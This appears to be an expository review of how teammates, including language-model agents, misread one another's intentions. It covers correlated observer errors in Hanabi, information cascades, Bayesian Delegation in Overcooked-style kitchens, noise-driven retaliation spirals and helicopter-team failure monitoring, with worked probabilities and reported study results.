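In task assignment, confusing two rules that suit the same type of task never triggers the penalty. The break-even accuracy for such errors was 26% in every setting, whereas for errors that crossed types it rose from 69% to 82%. Beaumaster and Schrater trained seven classifiers with accuracies of 42% to 53%, below the general break-even accuracy in every setting. Acting on their output was still better than ignoring it in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty, because fewer than 0.4% of the classifiers' errors led to a task of the wrong type.

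*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines when an agent can complete a task despite having wrong models of others. In one example, a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent has to match the partner's choice once. The agent considers two models of the partner, one that always chooses right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each correctly predicts only about half of the partner's moves, but both predict right for the second move, so the agent succeeds by the second move.

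Now suppose that the agent's only model of its partner is the sequence right, left, right, left. The agent makes the opposite choice to its partner every time, always expects to succeed, and never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues prove that, when speed does not matter and two conditions hold, an agent with wrong models is as likely to complete its task as one with correct models. The wrong models must never trap it in such a loop or lead it to an action it would not have chosen if it had known the truth.

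Hanabi players sometimes mislead a teammate on purpose. In a move called a finesse, one player gives a hint that makes a teammate wrongly believe that one of their cards, a red 2, is already playable. The player whose turn comes in between sees the mistake coming and infers that the hint only makes sense if they hold the red 1 themselves. They play it first, which makes the red 2 playable. Bard and colleagues note that a single hint token has then produced two successful plays.

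How much harm a wrong model does also depends on how the agent plans. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, tested two planners in a simple war game, using models of opponents that attack only when they have a certain numerical advantage. For the planner that evolved whole sequences of moves, a model of an opponent that waits for odds of 10 to 1 helped only if the real opponent waited for at least 9 to 1. Against opponents that attacked at lower odds, this planner did better by assuming that the enemy would never move. The other planner used tree search, which concentrates on the next move, and gained from almost any model of these opponents.

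In a wider tournament, fixed models lowered the average win rate of both planners. The rate fell from 57% to between 51% and 54% for the planner that evolved sequences, and from 53% to about 52% for tree search. Goodman and Lucas suspected that fixed models harm long plans more because those plans rely on the prediction at every step, but shortening the plans removed only part of the difference. The game was competitive, so a wrong model might do more or less harm in a cooperative team. *Position* (2024) reports a similar gap between prediction and performance in language models that played simple games with a partner. Some predicted the partner well but adapted poorly, and others did the reverse.

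### Two errors at once

Suppose two people carry a sofa behind a third person, and each guesses which door that person is heading for. Each guess is wrong 20% of the time, and the sofa jams if either is wrong. If the errors are independent, both guesses are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the sofa jams 36% of the time. If the carriers always make the same errors, it jams only 20% of the time.

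Suppose two lifeguards watch a swimmer who raises an arm, and each misreads the gesture 20% of the time. The swimmer is in danger only if both misread it. This happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same errors.

| How errors do damage | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either error ruins the task | 36% | 28% | 20% |
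| Only both errors together ruin it | 4% | 12% | 20% |

The two rows add up to 40% in every column because the probability that at least one observer is wrong plus the probability that both are wrong equals the sum of their individual error rates. If the observers are wrong together more often, the first probability falls by as much as the second rises.

Beaumaster and Schrater prove a more general version for any number of beliefs. A tendency for errors to occur together makes acting on the beliefs more worthwhile if an extra error adds less damage when other beliefs are already wrong, and less worthwhile if it adds more. A break-even accuracy measured with independent errors is therefore too strict for the sofa carriers and too lenient for the lifeguards. The theorem does not cover tasks that mix the two patterns.

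They also prove that when wrong beliefs interact in this way and acting on entirely wrong beliefs would do harm, no rule based on accuracy alone can be right for every recogniser. In the lifeguard example, each lifeguard is right 80% of the time. Suppose the team gains 1 if at least one of them is right and loses 9 if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, acting on their readings helps, with an average result of 0.96 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.60. If they share the same errors, the average falls to 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00, so acting does harm even though each lifeguard is just as accurate.

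### Shared misreadings in Hanabi

Hanabi with several lives mostly resembles the lifeguards' problem. If one player misreads a teammate's convention, another can still give the right hint to save the last copy of a card in that teammate's hand, unless all three observers share the misreading.

Beaumaster and Schrater compared teams whose beliefs were equally accurate but whose errors were either independent or shared by every observer. With two or more lives, sharing the errors reduced the benefit by between 0.17 and 0.35 of what was achievable, and the teams lost 28% to 36% more irreplaceable cards. With five lives, shared errors raised the break-even accuracy, above which acting on the beliefs helps, from 62% to 73%. At 70% accuracy, acting on the beliefs had a benefit of 0.26 with independent errors and −0.09 with shared ones.

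The researchers had predicted that shared errors would help when the team had only one life, because a single bad play then ends the game and shared errors affect fewer different teammates. The prediction failed, with a difference of 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.030). The gain from fewer fatal plays and the loss of backup apparently cancelled out. Of the 73 predictions the researchers registered in advance, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and 1 went unscored.

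A recogniser's design can also lead observers to make the same errors. One tested recogniser used Bayes' rule to infer each player's convention from how players responded to hints. It worked from public evidence and gave every observer the same answer. In two settings where its accuracy was above the break-even level for independent errors, the team scored 0.23 lower on the benefit scale than if it had ignored the recogniser.

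### Accurate observers that fail together

Separate observers can still make the same errors if they reason alike. Beaumaster and Schrater had five language models read the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games and name each player's convention. They sampled each model four times per game and gave each observer on a team a different sample from the same model. The results below cover only teammates who had received a hint, since a player's response to a hint was the only evidence of their convention.

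| Observers | Accuracy of one observer | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured | Equivalent number of independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 3.4% | 15.8% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 0.15% | 9.0% | 1.11 |
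| Four Claude models, mixed | 82.6% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 1.48 |

From GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5, the individual error rate fell from 32% to 11%, but the probability that all three observers misread a teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. The last column shows how many independent observers, each as accurate as the model, would all be wrong as often as these three were. It is the logarithm of the joint error rate divided by the logarithm of the individual error rate. Three copies of Opus 5.5 gave little more protection against misreading a teammate than one copy did.

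The better models had eliminated many of the errors that varied between samples, and most of their remaining errors appeared in every sample. When one sample from GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate, the other three did too in 41% of cases, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. Since there are only two conventions, observers who are both wrong always hold the same wrong belief.

Much of the overlap in errors came from some teammates' misleading or ambiguous responses, which caused errors in every model. The rest was specific to each model and was largest for Opus 5.5. When the opening rounds contained no evidence about a teammate, most samples answered "A", the convention that the prompt listed first. Mixing four Claude models lowered the joint error rate to 7.5%, even though the mixed team was less accurate on average than three copies of Opus 5.5. With more time to reason, Opus 5.5 used 13 times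 as many tokens but was no more accurate about hinted teammates, and three copies were still worth only 1.10 independent observers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. Voting may therefore help less than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, although weaker models could have outvoted the best one even if their errors had been less closely related.

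Agents that reason alike can also misread each other. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model collect coloured balls without communicating. When each copy tried to predict the other's choice, it was right more than 90% of the time on tasks where they had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time on tasks where they had to choose different ones. On the latter tasks, if each expects the other to take the red ball, both switch to the blue one and collide. The predictions were most accurate on the tasks where the copies could succeed without them. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a related problem, in which coordination suffers because one agent reasons more deeply about its partner than the partner does about it.

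People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed a forecasting tournament with 6,608 participants. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors had been independent. Three members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were all wrong 1.21 times as often as three forecasters from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so the comparison does not prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared errors.

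### The Blind-Spot Gate

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test, the Blind-Spot Gate, for deciding in advance whether a team should act on a recogniser's output. First, they run simulations in which every belief is correct. They then make one belief wrong and measure how much the benefit changes, and repeat this with pairs of beliefs to see whether two errors do more or less damage together than separately. Finally, they measure how often the recogniser gets each belief wrong and how often it gets each pair wrong together. The estimated benefit is:

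B = b₀ + Σ q(u) × c(u) + Σ m(u,v) × I(u,v)

Here b₀ is the benefit when every belief is right, q(u) is the probability that belief u is wrong, and c(u) is the change in benefit if only u is wrong. In the last sum, which covers pairs of beliefs, m(u,v) is the probability that both are wrong, and I(u,v) is the extra change in benefit when they are wrong together. The team should act on the recogniser's output if B is above zero.

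For the lifeguards, b₀ is 1. A single error changes nothing, and two errors turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 9, so I is −10. With independent errors, B = 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.60. With shared errors, B = 1 − 10 × 0.20 = −1.00. Both match the direct calculations.

The researchers compared this test with other rules on 57 combinations of language-model team, task and penalty. They made each decision using half the games, scored it on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. In the table, a harmful approval means acting on a recogniser that clearly made the team worse, and a missed opportunity means rejecting one that clearly made it better. Regret is the average benefit lost through wrong decisions.

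| Rule for deciding whether to act | Harmful approvals per split | Missed opportunities per split | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.056 |
| Costs of single errors | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0.085 |
| Costs of single errors and pairs, assuming independence | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.023 |
| Blind-Spot Gate | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.021 |
| Trial of the recogniser in the team | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Trial with a 95% safety margin | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.021 |

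Counting only the harm from single errors worked worse than using accuracy, because most of the harm from a shared misreading in Hanabi comes from combinations of errors. The gate avoided every clearly harmful approval, but so did a cautious trial with the same regret. The gate's advantage is that the team doesn't have to act on the recogniser first. It also needs fewer games played with the recogniser. In Hanabi, the gate beat an ordinary trial with up to 20 such games, matched it at 40 and did worse from 80 onwards.

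Beaumaster and Schrater had developed the gate on these 57 combinations, so they also tested it on recognisers they had not used to design it. For the task-assignment classifiers, an accuracy rule rejected every use and had a regret of 0.479, compared with 0.004 for the gate. For the Bayesian recogniser in Hanabi, the accuracy rule approved at least one clearly harmful use in 17 of the 20 splits. The gate approved one such use, in a single split, although the researchers had predicted none.

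The gate accounts only for pairs of errors. In task assignment, Claude Haiku 4.5 made about eight errors per episode, but many of them gave similar workers the same wrong label and did little harm. The gate rejected the model's output in the mildest setting, even though acting on it brought a benefit of 0.18. In Hanabi, adding the effect of all three observers misreading the same teammate did not improve the predictions, and the estimates of that effect were too noisy.

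The gate also requires a simulator in which researchers can set each agent's beliefs, and it assumes that the recogniser's errors are unrelated to how much harm an error would do at that moment. That assumption may be hard to meet in goal recognition. A recogniser is most likely to be wrong during a non-distinctive prefix, and a teammate who has to choose a route before the paths separate must act during that period. An estimate based on the average error rate and the average harm per error would then be too low.

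A simpler precaution in Hanabi was to hold back any hint that depended on a teammate's convention until there was evidence of what that convention was. In all 30 settings tested, players using the Bayesian recogniser did better this way than by acting on every belief. After one round of watching, holding back gave a benefit of 0.30, while acting on every belief gave between −0.18 and −0.74. Players who can communicate could also ask the teammate.

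### Ranking explanations by cost

The gate determines whether to use a recogniser at all. An older proposal, from Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2007) in *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)*, helps an observer choose between explanations while watching, by ranking hypotheses by expected cost or benefit to the observer instead of by probability alone. Avrahami-Zilberbrand (2009), in *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition*, explains that many recognisers return only the few most likely hypotheses, and so discard unlikely ones that would mean serious danger or a valuable opportunity.

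*Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* gives the example of an airport passenger who bends down. The observer cannot see whether the passenger is picking up a suitcase (60% likely) or putting one down (40% likely). Ranked by probability, picking one up comes first. If putting one down has a cost of 10 because the passenger may abandon it, its expected cost is 0.4 × 10 = 4, while the expected cost of picking one up is 0. Ranked by expected cost, putting one down comes first.

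Costs can also accumulate over time. In a simulation by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, each apparent lane change added 10 to a driver's total cost, so repeated zigzagging soon produced a high total. With an alarm threshold of 50, the recogniser identified all 100 dangerous drivers and cleared 99% of the safe ones. A real road would be a harder test, because the simulation used known observation noise and hand-chosen costs.

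Weighing harm by probability differs from always assuming the worst. An earlier air-combat program by Tambe and Rosenbloom assumed that an ambiguous turn was preparation to fire a missile, however unlikely that was. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that an opponent known to be timid is more likely to be running away, and that the observer should consider this when the worst case is harmful but not fatal.

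Their method assigns costs to explanations, not to the observer's possible responses, so the alarm threshold has to reflect the cost of a false alarm. When that cost is known, the break-even formula gives a threshold. Suppose that checking a suitcase costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the passenger has abandoned it. A justified check gains 9 and an unnecessary one loses 1, so L is 1/9 and the break-even accuracy is 10%. A guard whose suspicion is 40% likely to be right should therefore check the suitcase, even though the suspicion is probably wrong.

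## How does one misreading spread through a team?

A cook fills a large pot with water to wash vegetables for a salad, then goes to fetch them. A helper thinks she is making pasta, puts the pot on a burner and leaves a packet of spaghetti beside it. A second helper, who did not see the cook, notices the pot and the packet and starts a tomato sauce. A third notices the sauce and grates some cheese. When the cook returns, everyone seems to have agreed on pasta, so she makes that instead of the salad. The first helper now has good reason to think the guess was right.

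Only the first helper misread the cook. The other two drew sensible conclusions from what their colleagues were doing. This chain is a cascade, unlike the shared misreadings in the previous section, where several observers make the same error from the start. Once the cook responds by boiling spaghetti, her behaviour fits the wrong reading, which hides the error.

A cascade can develop when helpers treat one another's actions as evidence but cannot see what those actions were based on. The second helper saw the spaghetti but did not know that the choice of spaghetti was based on one glance at a pot of water. The error does more harm when actions are hard to reverse. Anyone can take a pot off a burner, but a finished sauce is wasted if the team goes back to making salad.

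### How two wrong guesses can mislead everyone

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of why people copy one another's choices, which also applies to teams. Suppose a teammate has one of two equally likely goals, A or B. Helpers arrive one at a time, and each privately reads the goal correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each sees the earlier helpers' choices but not their readings, then commits to preparing for A or B.

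The first helper follows its own reading. If the second helper's reading conflicts with the first helper's choice, the evidence is tied, and we assume the second helper follows its own reading. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two readings. If both chose A and the third helper reads B, the two readings for A and one for B give A a probability of 70%, so the third helper does best to choose A. The fourth helper knows that the third would have chosen A whatever it saw, so it learns nothing from that choice. It faces the same decision as the third, as does every later helper, so they all choose A.

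If the first two helpers disagree, their readings cancel out and the third starts over. In each pair, both helpers are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they disagree with probability 0.42. Disagreement only restarts the process, so the team eventually settles on the wrong goal with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%.

| How the helpers decide | Probability of settling on the wrong goal |
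|---|---|
| In turn, following their own reading in a tie | 15.5% |
| In turn, tossing a coin in a tie | 24.7% |
| In turn, when everyone knows the first helper is right 71% of the time | 29% |
| Majority vote of 11 independent readers | 7.8% |

The original model uses the coin toss. It does worse because the second helper may copy the first by chance, so the third can join a cascade that rests on a single reading. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), points out that a slightly overconfident second person improves everyone else's decisions, because that person's choice always reveals a private reading.

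A team does worse when its first helper is slightly better than the rest. If the first is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second defers to the first even when its own reading differs, and so does everyone after that, so the whole team depends on one reading. According to the review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones. Some courts still do this, including those of the US Navy.

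The table leaves out a drawback of the vote, which is that helpers who act on their own readings alone are wrong more often than helpers who watch one another. In a team of 11, they are wrong 30% of the time, compared with an average of 20% for helpers who watch one another, including the early ones. Keeping the readings independent therefore helps only if the team can combine them before anyone acts, or if many more helpers will arrive later and follow the majority.

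Once a cascade has begun, further agreement adds no evidence. If everyone so far has chosen A, the hundredth helper should still assign A a probability of only 84.5%, which is what the first two matching choices justify. A recogniser that treated ten matching choices as ten independent readings would assign it 99.98%.

### What stops a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can break it. Suppose everyone is following two wrong readings, and then all the helpers see the teammate do something as informative as one private reading. If this action points to the right goal, the wrong goal's lead falls from two readings to one, and the next helper goes by its own reading again. A late helper with a better view can also break the cascade. If it is right 90% of the time, its reading outweighs the two behind the cascade, and helpers who know how good its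 view is will start to use their own readings too.

Helpers could also report what they saw instead of only acting on it. When everyone can see all the private readings, a long enough sequence of helpers almost certainly finds the right goal. Another remedy is to hide the first few choices until several helpers have made up their minds. The review adds that cascades generally do not form when actions can vary finely enough to reflect every small change in belief. A helper that can only fetch a plate or a bowl shows which goal it favours, but not how strongly. If helpers also moved more slowly when unsure, others could recover some of that information.

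### What real teams do differently

The model leaves out several features of teamwork, some of which make a wrong cascade more likely and others less likely. Helpers often act at the same time and see only some of their colleagues. Their readings may also share errors, which would make two matching choices weaker evidence than they are in the model and a wrong cascade more likely.

A real teammate usually keeps moving, so later helpers have more evidence than earlier ones. In the original paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much such public evidence helps when private readings are right 75% of the time. By the thousandth person, the probability of a correct cascade is 81% without public evidence and 98% with an average of ten public readings along the way. New moves don't help during a non-distinctive prefix, because they fit both goals. They can also mislead helpers if the teammate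 has begun to adapt to the wrong help, as the cook did.

In the model, a helper's reward does not depend on what the others choose. In a kitchen, however, a second person grating cheese is no use, so a helper has a reason to do something different, which weakens the cascade. When helpers must act together, as when two people lift a table, copying the others is worthwhile even if they are wrong, and a little new evidence may no longer be enough to change what the helpers do.

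The model also assumes perfect reasoning. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to earlier choices, though the choices were about songs, not intentions. Agents chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents for each of 13 language models in each of two conditions. One condition only displayed the counts, and the other also sorted the songs by popularity.

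For all 13 models, when lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. The recommendations also departed from independent judgment about four times as far as in an earlier experiment with people, though the comparison is rough because the people listened to the songs and downloaded them. Models that reason before answering departed less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human result.

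### When two agents each leave the job to the other

In the cascade model, later agents infer the intentions of earlier ones. When agents act at the same time, they must infer each other's intentions simultaneously. For example, two fielders run for a ball, each decides that the other will catch it, and it lands between them. Or each sees the other slow down, so both go for the catch and collide.

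Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, designed a method called Bayesian Delegation for this problem. They tested it in simulated kitchens based on the video game Overcooked, where agents chop, plate and deliver food without communicating. Each agent keeps a probability for every allocation of agents to subtasks. With two agents and two subtasks there are four allocations, because both agents may work on the same subtask. Each agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, picks the most likely allocation and does its own part of it.

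Suppose Ana and Ben have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, and all four allocations start out equally likely. Ana takes a step that has a probability of 0.8 if she wants the tomato and 0.4 if she wants the lettuce. Ben takes a step that has a probability of 0.5 if he wants the tomato and 0.6 if he wants the lettuce. Multiplying the probabilities for each allocation and dividing by their sum gives:

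| Ana | Ben | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | lettuce | 0.48 | 36% |
| tomato | tomato | 0.40 | 30% |
| lettuce | lettuce | 0.24 | 18% |
| lettuce | tomato | 0.20 | 15% |

Both agents pick the first allocation, even if Ben had meant to chop the tomato. The method deliberately ignores what each agent privately knows about its own plan and uses only the moves everyone can see. If each agent gave its own plan extra weight, the two could reach different conclusions from the same moves. They can still disagree occasionally, because each estimates the value of the moves with its own planner, which is partly random.

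Wang and colleagues compared the method with simpler agents on nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. A shuffle is a move that undoes the previous one, such as when two agents in a corridor keep stepping to the same side.

| Agents | Steps to finish, two agents | Steps, three agents | Shuffles, two agents | Shuffles, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 1.01 | 1.64 |
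| Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Equal starting beliefs, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 | 5.32 | 5.02 |
| Ignores the others' subtasks | 71.1 | 75.9 | 17.17 | 12.04 |

With two agents, much of the benefit came from starting beliefs that favoured allocations the team could finish quickly. Updating those beliefs from the others' moves saved only about two more steps, compared with nearly seven for three agents, who have more ways to clash. Agents that never updated their beliefs could also get stuck, for example when one held a plate, the other held the lettuce, and neither put its item down for the other to take. Agents using Bayesian Delegation could break such deadlocks by yielding, but they could not tell when they had finished their own part of a shared subtask and had no way to ask.

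Later work found similar failures in other settings. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), simulated robots divided tasks without communicating. Those that reasoned only shallowly about one another duplicated tasks. Deeper reasoning made little difference in pairs but helped considerably in teams of four or more. It can also cause failures, as in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, where two language-model agents each expected the other to change its choice after a failed round. If both wait for the other to change, they fail again.

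Teammates can misread each other's intentions even when they can talk. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that some agents claimed the same task at the same time and carried it out in different ways. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in pairs, successful pairs sometimes agreed explicitly on who would do which part, so neither had to infer it.

### An accident that looks like hostility

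A misreading can also spread back and forth between two agents. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studied this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The players therefore have partly conflicting interests, unlike teammates who share a goal. Each intended move has a fixed probability, called the noise level, of flipping to the opposite move, so a player may defect by accident.

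The researchers' agent treats the other player's intention as hidden and the move as noisy evidence of it. Let ε be the noise level and p the agent's estimate, learned during play, that the other player will mean to cooperate after a round in which both meant to. After the agent sees a defection, the probability that the other player meant to cooperate is:

P(meant to cooperate | defected) = ε × p / (ε × p + (1 − ε) × (1 − p))

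If this is above one half, the defection was probably an accident. The agent also plans five rounds ahead, so the probability that the other player will keep meaning to cooperate for five rounds, p⁵, matters too. When two such agents played each other, the results were:

| Noise level | Learned p | A defection was an accident | Five rounds of cooperative intent | Rounds in which both cooperated |
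|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 52% | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% | 52% | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 76% | 36% | 26% | 25% |

More noise would make an accident a better excuse if p stayed the same, but p falls because the agents really do retaliate. An accidental defection leads one agent to believe that the other is hostile, so that agent defects on purpose. The other correctly reads this as deliberate and retaliates. Each such exchange lowers both agents' learned estimates of p, which makes the next accident harder to forgive. Only the first reading in the spiral is wrong, so recognizing the later moves more accurately would not stop it.

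At 5% noise, agents that inferred intentions cooperated more than agents that took every move at face value. At 15% noise they scored lower than those simpler agents, whose cooperation declined gradually. Cooperation did not collapse against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move and so forms no beliefs that an accident could distort. Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intentions gave a consistent advantage against this strategy, though a small one in their preliminary runs. At 10% noise, both players cooperated in 63% of rounds with the inferring agents and 57% with the simpler ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the inferring agents knew the exact noise level and the simpler ones did not.

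Agents that initially expected the other player to return cooperation avoided most of the collapse. They still cooperated in 71% of rounds at 15% noise, compared with 26% for agents without that expectation. Slower learning also helped. In the preliminary runs at 10% noise, agents that revised their model of the other player every 50 rounds cooperated 74% of the time, compared with 17% for those that revised it every five rounds.

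The researchers repeated the experiment with the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating and neither gains by betraying a cooperator. Cooperation declined gradually as noise increased, and inferring intentions made little difference. The spiral is therefore better evidence about partners who can gain from betrayal than about a team whose members all want the same result.

### How errors travel through language-model teams

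Teams of language models pass messages, which gives errors another way to spread. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 execution logs from such teams and sorted the errors in messages between agents into four types. In 36.8% of cases, a message contained a wrong fact or a damaged result, and in 29.1% it left out something important. In 27.3%, the agents used the same word or name for different things. In the remaining 6.8%, an agent received a task it was not suited to.

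The researchers then built AgentAsk, a small language model that checks each message and decides whether to ask a question, and if so, whom and what to ask. They added it to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The abstract reports a gain of up to 4.69 points, but that figure comes from a version in which GPT-5 asked the questions. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-5 was 0.2 points more accurate than AgentAsk but added 29% to the running time, while AgentAsk added 8%.

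After one question, AgentAsk detected no need for another in 82.5% of omissions but only 58.3% of confused references. These cases count as resolved, so the figures could include errors that AgentAsk failed to notice.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated errors more directly. They gave each agent one of the facts needed for a legal, financial, medical or software decision, then looked for error uptake, in which an agent relies on a false or unsupported claim from an earlier message. They deleted the sentences that relied on such claims, left the original errors in place and had a model make the final decision again. The success rate rose by 1.3 to 7.6 percentage points, but the gain was statistically significant only for teams of the larger of two Qwen3 models. The other agents did not redo their messages, so the test measures how repeated errors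 affect the final decision, but not how they change the rest of the discussion.

Reading earlier messages also has benefits. When Park and colleagues inserted correct conclusions that combined the available facts, the success rate rose by 5.7 to 17.7 points, more than when they removed repeated errors. Agents that spoke in turn did better than agents that answered simultaneously when a Qwen3 model made the final decision, but simultaneous answers did best when GPT-5.5 made it. Keeping answers separate helps only if someone can combine them well, as with the 11 independent readers.

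These are errors of fact or communication, and none of the four types in the AgentAsk audit is a misread intention. Other studies come closer to measuring misread intentions but don't isolate them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes misread questions among its categories, and *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) lists many facts that agents stated or assumed without confirming them. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) counts cases of a model misjudging what its partner knows, which could lead it to misread what the partner is trying to do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents with a poor grasp of one another's goals may duplicate work or leave gaps, but presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

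No study appears to have followed a single misread intention through a team of language models. Researchers could do this by giving one agent a false belief about a teammate's goal, keeping every fact about the task correct, and comparing the team's later actions with those of an identical team without the false belief. They would also need to let the misread teammate respond, since its response may correct the error or, as in the kitchen, seem to confirm it.

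## Can teammates notice that they have misread one another?

Three helicopters in a military training simulation were flying to a waypoint. Two of them, the attackers, had to land there while the third, the scout, flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so the attacker never detected the waypoint and flew on towards the enemy with the scout while the other attacker landed. None of the programs piloting the helicopters noticed anything wrong. Kaminka and Tambe (2000) report in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* that each program believed the others were acting in coordination with it, because it had received no message to the contrary.

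In another run, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it. One attacker never received the message and stayed on the ground indefinitely while the other two continued the mission. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from this simulation and from simulated soccer. Human observers usually spotted these failures quickly, even without knowing the cause, because they could easily see that one attacker had landed and the other had not. The pilots could not stay in constant radio contact because they were in hostile territory, it would have required too many messages, and in some cases the radio itself had failed.

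### Eight explanations for three helicopters

Kaminka and Tambe gave the pilots a recogniser that watches the other helicopters and lists every plan that fits what each one is doing. The team had four plans, and everyone was supposed to follow the same one at any given time:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| F: fly to the waypoint | fly | flies |
| W: wait at the waypoint | land | flies |
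| H: halt on orders from headquarters | land | lands |
| J: join the scout | fly | lands |

Suppose all three pilots detect the waypoint and correctly switch to W. An outside observer sees two helicopters on the ground and one in the air. Each landed attacker may be following W or H, and the scout may be following W or F, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses about the team. A pilot knows its own plan, so an attacker watching the other two has only four hypotheses to consider.

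The recogniser chooses among them by coherence, which is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans in the hypothesis. With the scout listed first, (W,W,W) has a coherence of 3/1 = 3, (W,W,H) has 3/2 = 1.5 and (F,W,H) has 3/3 = 1. The recogniser picks the most coherent hypothesis and breaks ties at random, so here it correctly picks (W,W,W). Kaminka and Tambe reason that teammates are trying to agree, so they should agree more often than not.

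Suppose the attackers land but the scout misses the waypoint and keeps following the old flight plan, F. The three helicopters look the same as before, so an attacker's recogniser picks (W,W,W) again and raises no alarm. The attackers then wait for the scout's report on the enemy.

### One observer cannot avoid both kinds of error

Kaminka and Tambe tested all eight combinations of pilots detecting or missing the waypoint. In six of them, the pilots ended up on different plans. An attacker that preferred coherent hypotheses noticed the four failures in which the two attackers disagreed, but missed the two in which only the scout differed. When it preferred the least coherent hypothesis, it noticed all six failures but also raised false alarms in the other two cases.

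| Observer and rule | Failures noticed, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, prefers agreement | 4 | 0 |
| Attacker, prefers disagreement | 6 | 2 |
| Scout, prefers agreement | 6 | 0 |

A recogniser that prefers hypotheses in which teammates agree never raises a false alarm, provided it always lists the true plan among the possibilities. If everyone is following the same plan, the correct hypothesis is on the list and has the highest possible coherence, so the recogniser will pick either that one or another in which everyone agrees. By similar reasoning, a recogniser that prefers disagreement never misses a failure.

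An attacker following W sees the same thing whether the scout is following W or F, so its list of hypotheses is the same in both cases. A fixed rule based on coherence alone must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in one of them. As with a non-distinctive prefix, a cleverer way of choosing between explanations cannot replace the missing evidence.

A single observer can at least find out when it is unsure by applying both rules. If they give the same answer about whether there is a failure, that answer is correct, but if they differ, the observer has to check. An attacker using both rules would have had to check four of the eight cases, whereas one using only the rule that prefers disagreement would have had to check all eight.

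### Why several observers do better

The scout noticed the two failures that the attacker missed. When the scout was following plan F and the attackers had landed, their behaviour did not fit F. The scout's recogniser inferred that they were following H when they were in fact following W, but it was still right that the team had split. To notice a disagreement, a pilot only has to know that a teammate's behaviour does not fit the pilot's own plan.

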